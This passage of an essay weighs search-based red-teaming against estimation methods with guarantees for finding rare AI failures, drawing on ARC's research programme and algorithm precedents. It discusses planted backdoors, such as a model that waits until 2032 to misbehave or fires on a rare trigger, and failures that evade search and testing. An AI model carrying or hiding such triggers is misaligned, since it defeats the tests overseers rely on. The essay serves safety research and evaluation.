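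This explanation is still incomplete. Bach, Black and colleagues point out in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025) that fewer than 0.1% of the entries in most real linear programs are non-zero, whereas smoothed analysis adds noise to all of them. If the noise affects only the non-zero entries, one version of the simplex method is still slow on Klee and Minty's cube. The numbers in real programs also depend on one another. In one standard test problem, independent changes of 0.1% made the original solution violate one of the constraints by 150% on average. Bach and colleagues instead model how commercial and open-source solvers work, including the small errors they tolerate, and prove that the method runs in polynomial time under that model.

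The simplex method was thus a sensible choice for more than 50 years before anyone had a good theory of why it worked. By the same reasoning, developers can use search before they have a theory of why it works. But the interior-point methods show that a loss by the first method with a guarantee is weak evidence about how the next one will perform.

### When someone chooses the inputs

The comparison with AI safety fails because the inputs are chosen differently. The costs and limits in a workshop's linear program don't depend on which algorithm its owner uses, but an attacker chooses a prompt because it makes the model fail.

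Hash tables are a closer precedent. A hash table stores each item in one of many buckets, chosen by a quick calculation on the item. Lookups are fast as long as the items are spread out. If ten random items go into 1,000 buckets, the chance that they all land in the same one is 10⁻²⁷, so programmers could reasonably ignore that case while nobody was trying to cause it.

In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) caused a hash table's worst case on purpose. They used about an hour of processor time to find short strings that the programming language Perl hashed to zero. Any combination of these strings also hashed to zero, so they could join them in threes to make about 100,000 inputs for the same bucket. Perl took almost two hours to store these inputs, compared with two seconds for similar inputs that didn't collide. In another test, they attacked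 a program that monitors networks for intruders. The attack needed less bandwidth than a dial-up modem provides, and it made the program drop up to 71% of its traffic.

Universal hashing, an existing fix with a worst-case guarantee, picks its hash function at random, so an attacker can't predict which items will collide. Crosby and Wallach found that it performed comparably to ordinary hashing and was provably secure against these attacks. It would have shown no advantage on a benchmark of ordinary inputs, but it was the better choice for a server that accepts data from strangers.

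This case supports guarantees over average-case tests, but not over search. Crosby and Wallach found their inputs by searching, using the source code. A developer who had hired a red team to attack the hash table would have learned about the problem without any theory. A worst-case method is necessary only if a search as good as the attacker's would miss the failure.

AI models may contain such failures for two reasons that have no counterpart in linear programming. An attacker may plant one, or developers may repeatedly fix what search finds until the remaining failures are mostly ones search can't find. Smoothed analysis gives little reassurance here because it assumes that noise is added after the adversary chooses the input. Someone who controls every character of a prompt can keep that noise out, unless the developer adds it deliberately, as in randomized smoothing.

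### What to deploy, fund and claim

A developer who has to test a model this month should give a lost benchmark close to full weight if the benchmark resembles the job. Search finds failures that developers can fix, and the methods for estimating rare failures that work today are mostly forms of search or simple extrapolation. For example, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on real chatbots. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* describes extrapolating from mixtures of the tested model and a less safe one, and reports that this also works on a whole testing process, such as an automated red team that talks to the model over several turns. If the failure rate falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1% across three equally spaced mixtures, it should be about 0.01% at the next step. This pattern is only an observation and may not hold elsewhere.

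The exception is a method whose guarantee adds almost no overhead, such as universal hashing. A developer can adopt such a method before it wins a benchmark.

A funder should care more about how much the evidence changes the expected benefit than about which method is ahead now. Suppose Christiano's 0.4-percentage-point reduction in risk came entirely from the 10% chance that ARC reaches its ambitious goals. If "useful" in the update above means reaching those goals, an ordinary loss would lower the expected reduction to 0.34 points, and a loss on search-resistant failures would lower it to about 0.1. A funder barely willing to fund the project might stop in either case, but one who considers it several times better than the alternatives should continue after the ordinary loss.

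Christiano and Matolcsi disagree less about funding than their forecasts suggest. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that building scientific understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work, and that fundamentally new methods deserve a bit of effort. He also concedes a main argument against joining ARC, that existing methods may well work in principle and fail only because developers apply them badly. Matolcsi's preferred experiments could therefore deserve a large share of the money even if Christiano is right about ARC.

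The strictest standard applies to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A method's promise should not count as evidence there. Whether a lost benchmark matters depends on the kind of result the method produces. A proof that someone has checked is valid even if it comes from the slowest verifier in the competition. QLD's estimates depend on an independence assumption, so its errors on a benchmark are direct evidence about how far to trust it.

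Matolcsi gives an example of how such an estimate could make a safety case too optimistic. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unkind and extremely unnecessary, and each property appears in two of 10,000 test prompts. If the properties are independent, all three coincide in about eight prompts in a trillion. But people who write cruel messages may also tend to write false and pointless ones. If the three coincided once in a million prompts, the tests would almost certainly miss it, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of 125,000. ARC accepts that studying the weights wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the link between the properties comes from the people who write the prompts.

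Winning a benchmark also supports only limited claims. A developer whose attacks found nothing can say that these attacks, with this budget, found no failure. She needs another argument to cover failures that her attacks couldn't have found. Without one, she could limit what the model is allowed to do or monitor it in use, and base the safety case on those measures instead.

### Combining search with estimation

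Hilton's plan for using these estimators combines the two approaches. Developers would search for a suspicious distribution of inputs, then use an estimator to calculate how often the model fails on it. Finding such a distribution is easier than finding a failing input. In his example of a model that waits until 2032 to misbehave, a tester doesn't know who will be president then, so she randomizes the name and other details she can't predict.

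Search might never find an input that gets every detail right. An estimator that found the model's checks for those details could still estimate how often inputs would pass them all, and developers could train the model to reduce that rate.

Hilton adds that a distribution can be implicit, such as "all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros". Nobody would have to produce such an input, but the estimator would have to reason about inputs it can't sample. That might eventually help with a trigger like the factors of RSA-2048, which any explicit distribution would almost never include.

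This plan's weakness is that search will also find distributions on which the estimator is wrong. A tester can catch false alarms when the estimated failure rate is high enough to check. If the estimator reports one failure in 10,000, 100,000 random runs should produce about ten failures. She has no similar check for failures that the estimator rates as practically impossible. Planting failures with known rates can show how often the estimator gives that rating wrongly, but only for the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant.

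### When a programme should stop

Christiano calls ARC's plan a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" and says that if it fails, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6–12 months. His replies to readers give some idea of how. ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training. He would count it as a huge milestone to explain the networks in AlgZoo, a collection of very small networks trained on simple tasks. For a chess program, he wants an estimator that predicts how often it wins from a given position with less computation than playing the games would take.

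The scaling test is the most useful of these because ARC can start applying it to small networks. Suppose explaining a network with 1,000 parameters takes as much compute as training it. A model with a trillion parameters is about 30 doublings larger. If the ratio of explanation compute to training compute rises by 10% with each doubling, explaining the larger model takes about 17 times as much compute as training it, which is heavy but conceivable. If the ratio doubles each time, explaining the model takes about a billion times as much. A method whose ratio rises by 10% per doubling is therefore a better bet than one whose ratio doubles, even if the first loses to search on every small network and the second wins on all of them.

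The milestones need a scoring rule that ARC fixes in advance. One reader replied to Christiano that their own tool had already explained the AlgZoo networks, and that its accuracy figure for a 432-parameter network matched random sampling to six decimal places. Such a close match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because random samples are noisy. An independent prediction should differ from them slightly, while a calculation that merely sorted the errors in the same sample would agree exactly.

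It is also unclear what would end the programme as a whole. ARC can always attribute a failure to not having found the right explanation yet. Winer, an ARC researcher, calls continued failure on small examples a red flag but gives no deadline for success.

A firmer rule would test the estimator on small trained networks with planted failures that are hard to find by search, first giving it the correct explanation of each one. If it still couldn't beat the best constant guess using about as much compute as training took, ARC should drop that approach, because finding explanations automatically wouldn't help. If it succeeded with the explanation but couldn't find one by itself, Christiano's second bet would look doubtful. ARC could then reasonably continue for a fixed period if the growth in compute looked manageable, and should otherwise stop.

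The same networks could also provide strong evidence in ARC's favour. Suppose an estimator, without help, reported a failure in a network that a well-funded red team had passed as safe, and the person who planted the failure confirmed its rate. By the illustrative figures above, one such win would raise a 50% probability to 89%, provided that sham methods almost never did the same.
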